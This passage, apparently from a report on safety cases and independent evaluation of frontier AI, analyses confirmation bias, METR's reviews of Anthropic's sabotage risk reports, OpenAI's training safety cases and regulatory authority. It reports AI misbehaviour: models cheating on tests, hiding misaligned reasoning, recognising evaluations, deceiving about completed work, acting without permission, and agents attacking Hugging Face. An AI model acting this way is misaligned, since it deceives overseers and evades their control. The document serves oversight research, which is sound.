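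Leveson has a related worry, that reviewers can miss what a safety analysis leaves out. In a 2014 post to a system safety mailing list, she describes an air traffic control standard that agencies and experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written and vetted. She found its supporting analysis dangerously incomplete. It assumed that accidents happen only when components fail, and some of its probabilities, particularly those for human behaviour, came "from thin air". Having many reviewers had not helped, because they lacked a method for finding the omissions. Until better methods exist, she would rather regulators require specific tasks, such as a hazard analysis, than set a goal and ask developers to argue that they have met it.

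Other engineers on the list disagreed about how serious the bias is. Andrew Rae reported Leveson's view that a safety case can lead regulators to adopt its authors' mindset when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin asked why, in that case, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the American authorities don't suffer badly from the same bias, but he cited no measurements to show that they don't. Matthew Squair said he would trust safety cases more if they always had to survive "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more still if authors had to argue that their system was unsafe.

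Authors probably can't remove confirmation bias from a safety case by trying harder. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a case free of it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Hawkins tries to counteract it with a routine that requires authors to look for defeaters each time they break a claim into smaller ones, before they go any further. Counter-cases, like those that Barrett's team wrote about Google DeepMind's argument, serve a similar purpose after the case is finished. Hawkins illustrates his routine with a simplified insulin pump, so nobody yet knows how much bias it removes in practice.

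### Wilkinson's reply

Peter Wilkinson, who regulated the British offshore oil industry for HSE in the 1990s, responded to Leveson's paper in a 2011 review. He thought most of her recommendations were sensible but well known, and said that mature regimes in Britain and Australia already applied them. Those regimes put so much emphasis on a regulator that rigorously challenges every case because of confirmation bias. He thought her paper said too little about the regulator and too much about the Nimrod, whose safety case regime he considered seriously flawed.

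He also objected to her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He said that she gave no source and that North Sea data didn't support her claim. But his data began in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, so they can't show what accident rates were like before it.

Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore regime and was the principal architect of Australia's offshore safety authority, so he has expertise in these regimes and also a reason to defend them. His reply depends on a capable, high-status regulator that pays well. Where one exists, people writing a safety case know that a hostile reader will review it. The Nimrod safety case had no such reader, and most frontier AI developers don't have one either. Leveson's criticism may therefore apply more strongly to AI than to the North Sea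 offshore industry.

Her point about methods also holds despite his reply. A fearless regulator who shares the blind spots of the people who wrote the safety case will miss the same hazards. Frontier AI has few settled methods for finding hazards, so changing reviewers' attitudes would not be enough.

### What we know about whether safety cases work

Good evidence on whether safety cases work would settle much of this dispute, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find the existing evidence weak in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*. The main attempt to assess the effectiveness of safety cases relied entirely on published literature and interviews with practitioners. They consider reports of large projects that succeeded with safety cases little more than detailed anecdotes. All three work at the University of York, where much of the modern method originated, so they had no obvious motive to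 reach this conclusion.

The effect of safety cases is hard to measure because major accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases private, and no company will pay to build the same system twice so that researchers can compare two approaches. In the mailing list discussion, Rae noted that countries often introduce safety cases as part of sweeping changes, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the safety cases from that of the other changes. He also suspected that culture and customary practice might matter more than the choice of regulatory method.

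Wilkinson did cite one study, a 2003 literature review for HSE by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the claim that the regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way. Views on whether safety cases improved safety culture were mixed, though generally positive.

Habli and colleagues want researchers to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances, rather than whether they work. They sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the records that an existing aviation standard requires. Researchers would measure how well engineers understand how software could contribute to hazards, then count safety incidents over five years. They might find that a clearer argument makes almost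 no difference for a conventional braking system but reduces incidents in a system that taxis an aircraft without a pilot.

They also say such research might find, for example, that a benefit appears only when the people writing a safety case expect a regulator to review it rigorously. That finding would largely vindicate Wilkinson. It would also mean that a company can't get the benefit by writing safety cases for itself, unless its internal committee is equally demanding.

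There is some direct evidence of bad reasoning in safety cases. In 2006, William Greenwell and three colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on a survey of real arguments. They wrote it for professionals who work with safety arguments but may have no training in logic. Such a list helps a reviewer recognise reasoning like "It has flown for 30 years, so it is safe", which generalises from a record without showing that the record applies.

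Finding fallacies in safety cases isn't enough to support Leveson's claim that safety cases encourage bias. The author may have wanted the conclusion too much, or may never have learned to spot the mistake. A survey of safety cases also can't show whether people reason better when they follow prescriptive rules, which rest on arguments that nobody has to write down. Leveson's claim needs that comparison, and nobody seems to have made it.

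### Safety cases or risk reports for frontier AI

The same dispute has reached AI companies. Some AI safety researchers fear that writing safety cases will damage their colleagues' judgement, because it requires them to argue that a model is safe. Others say that writing a case has clarified their own thinking. One gives the example of a behaviour too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. A model might turn hostile in one conversation in ten million, then repeat to other copies of itself the argument that changed its behaviour. Working out how a case could rule this out led him to propose using a variety of models unlikely to share the same flaw.

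The same person could learn different things from drafting a safety case, depending on when they do it. They may learn a lot from claims that don't hold up if they draft it a year before release, when the design can still change. If they draft it the week before release, for a manager who has already scheduled the announcement, they will mainly learn how to word a case.

Critics of safety cases propose that developers publish risk reports instead. In a risk report, a developer describes the dangers it has found and the evidence about them, but doesn't have to conclude that the model is safe. The chatbot's developer might report that the model completed 14 of 192 valid tasks, that nobody tested conversations lasting several weeks, and that, in the developer's view, a trained biologist would benefit more than a novice.

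Supporters of risk reports argue that the reports take less work than safety cases and are easier to get governments to accept. These supporters also doubt that companies will be able to make convincing safety cases for much more capable models, and expect companies to release the models anyway. If so, an honest description of the danger would be more useful than a weak argument that the model is safe.

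Risk reports don't remove the bias, since the developer still chooses which dangers to investigate and how to describe them. They also make it easier to avoid deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A safety case has a top claim that an evaluator can reject, but a risk report can be accurate and still leave open whether anyone should accept the risk. The evaluator then has to construct the argument that the developer left out. Unless somebody decides in advance which findings would stop a release, the burden of proof moves away from the developer.

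Haddon-Cave's risk cases are a compromise between the two. They focus on hazards, but they still have to include an argument that the risks are under control and show where they are not. A frontier developer could write a risk case too.

Some of the critics also complain that researchers design tests that would support a safety case if the model passed but would change nobody's plans if it failed. An evaluator can check a developer's culture for this problem by asking, before a test begins, which result would delay the release and who would make that decision. If nobody can answer, the test is only there to make the case look stronger.

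### The evaluator's own culture

QinetiQ's staff and the members of the ministry's project team were all evaluators. Haddon-Cave described QinetiQ's approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant". The Nimrod safety case had neither a critical author nor a critical reader, though a critical developer and a compliant evaluator might produce a better result than the reverse. A 2018 survey, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, lists dependence on the regulator's culture among the published criticisms of safety cases.

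Deadlines affect evaluators as well as developers. ONR tells its inspectors that a company's timetable must not influence how deeply they look, but this is also a written procedure. Its effect depends on what happens when an inspector asks for two more weeks after a minister has announced the opening date.

Deference can keep a whole committee from raising a serious flaw. Suppose five people review a case with such a flaw, and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing it. If a person who notices speaks up 90% of the time, the chance that nobody mentions the flaw is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. If people speak up only 30% of the time, perhaps because the chair wrote the test plan, the chance is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. The second committee would need 19 members to do as well as the first. In practice it might need more, since people in large meetings often assume that somebody else will object.

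Haddon-Cave warns about the comfort of consensus, and says he is a great believer in "Mr Awkward at the back of the room". An organisation can make objecting easier by assigning the role to a different person each time, although an assigned objector may raise easy points and avoid the difficult one. Asking members to write down their doubts before the meeting, as Barrett's team did, probably helps more, because people find it harder to abandon a doubt they have written down.

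Evaluators need their managers' support to refuse a case. A refusal causes an obvious delay that somebody will complain about, but nobody will ever know if it prevented an accident. An evaluator whose managers overrule most refusals will learn to save them for extreme cases, and may eventually stop looking for reasons to refuse. A junior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave, "When a 3-Star is interested in safety, everyone is interested in safety." The MIT Energy Initiative's paper cites research that similarly found management's commitment to safety to be the most important difference between organisations with high and low accident rates.

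A committee may never have refused a safety case because its developers are excellent, or because its members expect a refusal to be overruled. An outsider can learn something by asking to see a committee's last refusal and finding out what then happened to the product and to the person who wrote the refusal.

### Judging culture without creating more paperwork

Sceptics object that nobody can measure culture well enough to use it in a decision. Surveys are the usual method, but staff who are afraid to tell their manager about a faulty test may also be afraid to admit that fear in their answers. A company can also prepare for a culture audit by writing a policy, training everyone in it and filing the attendance sheets.

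The history of safety cases supports this objection. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process and ignore the substance. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A culture audit done the same way would only add more paperwork.

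Evaluators can avoid some of this by tracing how the developer handled specific doubts instead of asking about attitudes. They might choose a few concerns from its internal records and find out who raised each one, who answered it and whether anything changed. They could also talk to junior staff without their managers present. This is slower than a survey, but a year of dated messages is harder to fake than a policy.

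Counting the doubts that employees raise is less useful. A low number could mean that the system is well designed or that employees are afraid to speak up, and once a company knows that evaluators are counting, its employees can quickly inflate the number with trivial concerns.

A better test is to compare the evaluator's findings with the developer's records. Suppose the evaluator finds ten significant defects in the chatbot's safety case. If the developer's staff had already recorded eight of them and the case mentions none, people are reporting problems and somebody is leaving them out of the case. If the staff had recorded only two, they either didn't notice the others or didn't feel able to mention them, and interviews might show which. With only ten defects, this comparison can't support a score.

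Evidence about a developer's safety culture can help an evaluator decide how much to check. If the developer's records show that staff raise doubts freely and managers deal with them, checking a few samples in depth may be enough. If the records show no doubts, or the evaluator can't see them, the absence of doubts in the safety case should count for very little, and the evaluator will have to look for reasons for doubt independently. But a good culture can't compensate for a missing argument. A developer whose staff are frank and careful may still have run only 300 test conversations when it needs 3,000 to support its claim.

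## Independence, access and the power to refuse

An evaluator looking for doubts that a developer's staff never raised needs independence, access and authority. Independence is the freedom to reach and publish an unwelcome verdict. It depends on who appoints and pays the evaluator and who controls what they publish. Access is what the evaluator may read and test, and whom they may question. Authority is the effect of a negative verdict, which can range from nothing to a ban on the release.

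Roughly speaking, access affects whether the evaluator finds a serious flaw, independence affects whether they report it, and authority affects whether anyone acts on the report. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator has an 80% chance of finding the flaw and a 90% chance of reporting it once found, and that there is a 10% chance anyone acts on the report. The review would then stop a seriously flawed case about 7% of the time. Access good enough to guarantee finding the flaw would raise that only to 9%, while a 50% chance of action on the report would raise it to 36%. In practice the three chances affect one another. For example, a developer may show less to an evaluator who can block its product.

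A reviewer can have independence, access or the power to refuse without having the other two. The outside team that reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming case was independent, but it had only public documents and no power over the release. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team sees unpublished material when it reviews the company's risk reports, but its members work for Anthropic. A company's board can cancel a release, but its members may have seen only a slide presentation about the risks.

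A reviewer's independence can depend less on who pays it than on who appoints it. British nuclear companies pay for most of ONR's work through charges, but they can't choose another regulator. METR, the model-testing organisation, refused payment for its report on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Refusing payment removed one reason to please OpenAI, but METR still needs a developer's consent to see internal material, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it reviews.

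### METR's first review of Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues describe the report as practice for possible future obligations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one by METR.

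According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out a more dangerous level of autonomy. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that no training had silently reduced the capabilities under test.

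METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic let it contact volunteers and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer models.

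Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded in training for innocent-looking reasoning may write it whatever it is doing, which would make the reasoning poor evidence of what the model will do. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

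METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic was overconfident in places. Anthropic had argued that the model could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that reasoning about a misaligned goal might be simple enough for the model to do without writing it down, and that the model might also recognise tests without saying so. METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research, which current systems might be able to do if a company took no precautions.

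### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

METR began its next official review on 11 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was already public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) draws on five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of another internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence to consider, but a reviewer deciding before the release would not have had it.

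Anthropic had also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR marked its agreement with this claim as "uncertain", partly because it expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour that was found elsewhere. In its own measurements, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although it had used different software and methods of detecting cheating for the two models.

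METR dropped or softened some of its objections after private exchanges with Anthropic. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that staff had done a basic manual check of those. METR then reduced its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment with a worrying result had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. Readers who can't see the correspondence have to trust METR's judgement on both points.

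### A conclusion that the evidence did not support

In February 2026, Anthropic also published a broader Risk Report. One section argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

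METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes why the survey of 16 employees was weak evidence. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have looked unanimous even though the risk was large. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a more dangerous level, which METR thought might have encouraged reassuring answers.

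Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR had seen only summaries of those conversations. The summaries gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure, but a conversation with an employer about a worrying answer can still push people towards a more reassuring one. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, so METR considered it inaccurate to report that no participant believed the model met it, and expected Anthropic to correct this.

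METR also had two objections to the logic. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields without explicitly arguing that AI research would be automated first. It also considered only full automation, though AI progress could still speed up enormously if people chose the direction and models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use supported that conclusion. But it said the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it. A safety case with that fault would be weak, even though the system was probably safe.

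METR's rating scale partly hides this. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the conclusion. METR found no critical issues because it already accepted the conclusion based on outside evidence. It wrote that without that evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have used the label. An evaluator who has to approve or reject a case needs separate ratings for the developer's argument and the system.

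| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and risk | Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage | Opus 4.6, sabotage | Opus 4.6 and less capable models, automated research |
| Did METR accept the conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Yes, relying substantially on outside evidence |
| Issues before revision | 6 significant, 17 minor | Not totalled | Not totalled |
| Change after revision | Down to 3 significant and 9 minor | 2 significant and 6 minor removed | 1 significant and 1 minor removed |

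The last row shows that Anthropic responded to criticism, but not how much stronger its evidence became. A company can resolve an objection by running a new experiment or by deleting an overconfident sentence. For the last review, METR removed issues because of changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published both versions of its review and advised readers to rely on the original, which assessed the report as METR had received it. ONR also rates a case as the company submitted it.

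### What METR could not do

Only Anthropic could have withheld these models. All of them were public before METR finished reviewing them, and Anthropic would not have had to withdraw them after a negative review. METR could influence the wording of the reports and what readers believed.

Anthropic also had some control over the reviews. It checked all three before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. For the two reviews in 2026, it had a general right to veto publication, which it didn't use. METR reports only one redaction, a minor issue that it reworded to reveal less about the model's training. METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

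A veto can mislead the public even if developers seldom use it. Suppose reviewers write 20 reviews, five of them negative, and developers block three of the negative ones. Readers then see two negative reviews out of 17, or 12%, when the true share is 25%. METR had a partial safeguard against this. Anthropic let it say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

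A developer can also choose how to describe an outside evaluator's findings. In its account of Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic reports that METR's external testing was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about automated AI research. That description may be fair, but it would also have been true of the May review, in which METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion and found its evidence inadequate. Readers need the evaluator's own account to know whether it found the evidence adequate.

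### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

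Most safety cases for AI concern release, but a model can do damage before it is released. The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, a developer should track how often a model recognises tests and set levels at which this would block further progress. The developer should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and a serious alert should pause the run automatically. The guidelines don't cover use of the model inside the company or by the public.

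A blocking level chosen in advance gives a case some authority even when the judge works for the developer, because going ahead anyway would openly break the company's own rule. The developer can still choose a lenient level or change it later, so someone else should have a record of the original level.

By November, OpenAI had started using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group, wording that leaves open which ones the group sees. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the determinations. The committee is less tied to the launch schedule than the team training the model, but it belongs to the same organisation.

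On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers but doesn't settle who decides whether they have met it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open enforcement and the role of governments.

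Access is a problem here too. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Regulators and evaluators can't tell whether a developer has exceeded the limits if they can't reproduce the measurement.

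### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around Risk Reports and, according to Semafor, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A negative verdict on a model is therefore less certain to lead to a pause than it was under the old pledge, although that pledge also depended on the company's own judgement.

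OpenAI attached a consequence to its safety cases, but its own staff judge them. Anthropic had an outside organisation review parts of its reports, but nothing required the company to act on the result. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, could provide a reviewer whom the managers had not picked. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust may request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

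### When a developer refuses its own model

Internal authority sometimes works. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more prone to continuing tasks without asking for permission.

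This is good evidence that OpenAI will withhold a model that fails its tests. It is weaker evidence that the company would withhold a model customers wanted, because Sam Altman, its chief executive, treated the decision as a normal one about a product that would not have been good for users. OpenAI also still had a recent model to sell, since the previous one was less than a month old.

OpenAI's pause in training, announced the same month, is a harder test. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and InfoCom reports that the company said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. Both companies chose when to stop and will choose when it is safe to resume.

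### What the law allows

The European Commission has the clearest legal authority over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on them. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can demand documents, request access to a model, including its source code, and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses these measures or denies access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

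On paper, the Commission has independence, access and authority. But a developer doesn't need its approval before releasing a model, and the Commission can require mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A British nuclear inspector can withhold permission because of a gap in a company's argument, whereas the Commission has to substantiate its own concern while the model is on sale. A recall also can't retrieve downloaded weights or undo anything a model did during training.

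Illinois's SB 315 brings in annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit can reveal a pattern across several decisions, such as a company repeatedly running out of time for its tests. It is badly suited to stopping a particular release, because a developer might launch several models between audits.

OpenAI supports a national framework similar to SB 315 that would override state laws on the same risks, but it opposes giving the evaluator a veto. Its June 2026 blueprint proposes mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. As quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the plan would have CAISI recommend mitigations but not "approve or block deployments". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the company took the same position on international standards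 in September, saying they would not automatically create licensing or mandatory reviews before release.

There are serious arguments against a veto. A government that can block a model can use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and an overcautious official can keep a useful product off the market for months. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in the same commentary on the blueprint, wants a civilian agency to do the testing mostly in the open, because he fears that classified tests could turn into a licensing system that nobody decided to create. These objections are strongest when the criteria are secret and nobody can appeal, and weaker when the regulator has to publish its reasons.

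Evaluators who cannot block a release can still influence it if their findings become public beforehand. A company would find it awkward to launch a model just after a government laboratory had publicly called its safeguards inadequate. If the findings stay private, the company can acknowledge them and release the model anyway.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

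The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

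The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe enough. Suppose the chatbot's developer intends its filter to block a list of 50 words, and the filter blocks all 50. An auditor could truthfully confirm that it works as intended, even if a novice can get the same dangerous answer by using a synonym. A good auditor would point this out, but the accord doesn't require the company to ask about it.

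Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. A company can therefore pick its own auditor, and none of the four commitments requires it to delay a release while it fixes a problem. The accord still has some benefits, since an external auditor might get access that no outsider had before, and a board committee that has received a written warning can't later claim ignorance. The signatories also accept that turning the steps into law may make sense.

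### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to allowing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. There was still no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI*, 2026).

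METR had already tried something similar on a small scale. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for weeks, with access to internal systems, to test the software the company uses to monitor its AI agents (METR, 2026). An Anthropic employee had proposed the collaboration.

Embedded evaluators could deal with the timing problem, one of the main weaknesses of METR's reviews. METR spent about ten weeks on the first review, three on the second and seven on the third, counting from the official start until METR published the review or submitted the final draft. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. An outsider who starts when the final model is ready can't finish a seven-week review in that time, but someone who has followed the training from the beginning might need only a few days to check what changed at the end.

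They would also need more colleagues. A team that takes 52 days for each review, as METR did for one section of one report, can complete seven a year. If the six signatories of the accord each released four major models a year, reviewing a single type of risk in each would take more than three such teams. Small organisations have to choose what to leave out, and METR's single employee interview in 2025 suggests that verifying the developer's answers can be among the first things they drop.

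An evaluator has access but little independence if the company can remove them at any time or if they need permission to publish, and they can't influence a launch if they get the results after it. The pledges will have little effect unless the agreement says who can dismiss the evaluator, which meetings and records are off limits, and what the company has to do if the evaluator objects. For a training run, it should also say whether the evaluator can pause the run or only ask someone else to.

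### Close cooperation or distance

METR's experience is a good argument for cooperation between evaluators and developers. METR asked questions that led Anthropic to discover that its account of the model's training might be wrong, and the company corrected its report before publication. A reviewer without contact with Anthropic could have criticized the missing information at length without learning that it would reveal a problem. Anthropic's private answers also kept METR from publishing objections that the company could easily have answered.

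Keeping reviewers at a distance from the company also has advantages. A reviewer who has spent months with a team may start to share its assumptions and may not want to embarrass colleagues. They also depend on the company for their next invitation. Nobody has measured how much this changes verdicts in AI. METR did publish an unfavourable assessment of Anthropic's evidence after months of close contact, so close contact doesn't always prevent criticism. But METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, so the reviews don't show what would happen if METR believed that a profitable model was dangerous.

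Reviewers at a distance from a developer tend to lack facts. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's judgement on whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could speed up expert work on biological weapons, recommended that the company develop new tests with outside help. But MCNAIR had to add "to our knowledge" when it stated when Anthropic had last introduced an automated test of that kind, which an evaluator inside the company could have looked up.

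Some of the conflict between cooperating with a company and staying independent of it comes from contracts and is fairly easy to remove. Several companies gave METR information about their internal use of AI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) without getting the right to approve the industry-wide publication. METR still warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could protect its secrets by redacting specific passages, with each redaction marked, while giving up any say over the verdict.

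Using two evaluators can reduce the rest of the conflict. One would work closely with the developer during training, ask questions and help it find mistakes. The other would first see the case when it was finished, and would decide whether to accept it, with the first evaluator's notes and the same access. A second evaluator takes more time and money, and might defer to the first. But someone who has spent six months helping to repair a safety case will find it hard to see that it should be rejected. ONR's inspectors avoid designing solutions for the companies they inspect for the same reason.

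## Shared standards for cases and reviews

Even with the access and authority to refuse a safety case, an evaluator needs a standard to judge it against. Nuclear inspectors have ONR's published principles and decades of recognised good practice, but evaluators of frontier AI often have to decide what a good case looks like while reading the one they are reviewing.

### What developers and evaluators can share

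A shared standard is anything that several developers or evaluators use to write or judge safety cases. Different kinds help with different weaknesses.

| Shared standard | Example for the chatbot | Weak case it helps an evaluator reject |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | An agreed definition of "novice" | One whose claim is too vague to test |
| Acceptance criteria | A limit on the yearly risk of a serious attack | One that shows the risk is low but not that it is low enough |
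| Argument templates | A standard outline for an inability argument | One with a missing step |
| Libraries of known defeaters | A list of doubts that sank earlier cases | One that ignores a familiar problem |
| Validated tests | A test that skilled biologists reliably pass | One whose tests a capable model might also fail |
| Incident records | Reports of misuse of similar chatbots | One that calls an event impossible after it has happened elsewhere |
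| Reviewer qualifications | Proof that a reviewer understands laboratory work | One with a fault that only a specialist would notice |

Three US agencies began some of this work in October 2026, when they published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

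The definition of a control incident leaves out actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. A developer could therefore truthfully report none even if attackers had hijacked its agents several times. An evaluator who knows the definition can refuse to count that record as evidence against misuse. The record should also include the number of runs, since ten incidents in a thousand runs are much worse than ten in a million.

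Validated tests are scarcer. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), researcher Sayash Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act, even when they only book a flight. A test that checks only the final booking would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

Once a test is public, developers can train their models on it, deliberately or by accident. One solution is to share the method but keep the questions private. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions that NIST, the US standards agency, launched a programme in July 2026 that evaluates models on withheld data.

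For acceptance criteria, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The levels, which it compares to the existing categories for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories, would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. An evaluator could then reject a case whose safeguards were meant for a less dangerous model, though the developer would still have to show that the required safeguards worked.

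### Why missing standards might let weak cases through

The main argument for shared standards has three premises and a conclusion.

- (a) An evaluator who refuses a case has to justify the refusal.
- (b) A refusal is easier to justify against a published criterion.
- (c) Novel systems have few published criteria.
- (d) Evaluators of novel systems may therefore let through doubts that would sink a case elsewhere.

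Suppose an evaluator objects that the chatbot was tested only on single questions, and the developer asks who decided that tests must include longer conversations. A nuclear inspector could cite a principle or the practice at other plants, but the chatbot's evaluator can offer only an opinion, which a manager who wants to launch soon may overrule.

Premise (a) can hold even though the developer has the burden of proof, because the evaluator still has to explain why a gap in the case matters, and a committee or a court may not accept the explanation. The premise is false for an evaluator who doesn't have to give reasons to anyone.

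Premise (b) is plausible, but developers can use published criteria too. If a weak case meets every published criterion, the evaluator may find it harder to reject than if none had been published.

Premise (c) holds better for risk limits and test methods than for logic. Google DeepMind's diagram cited threat modelling that its paper didn't contain, and a reviewer could see that without an AI standard. A shortage of criteria is therefore a poor excuse for accepting a case with a missing argument, but a better one for being unsure how many tests are enough.

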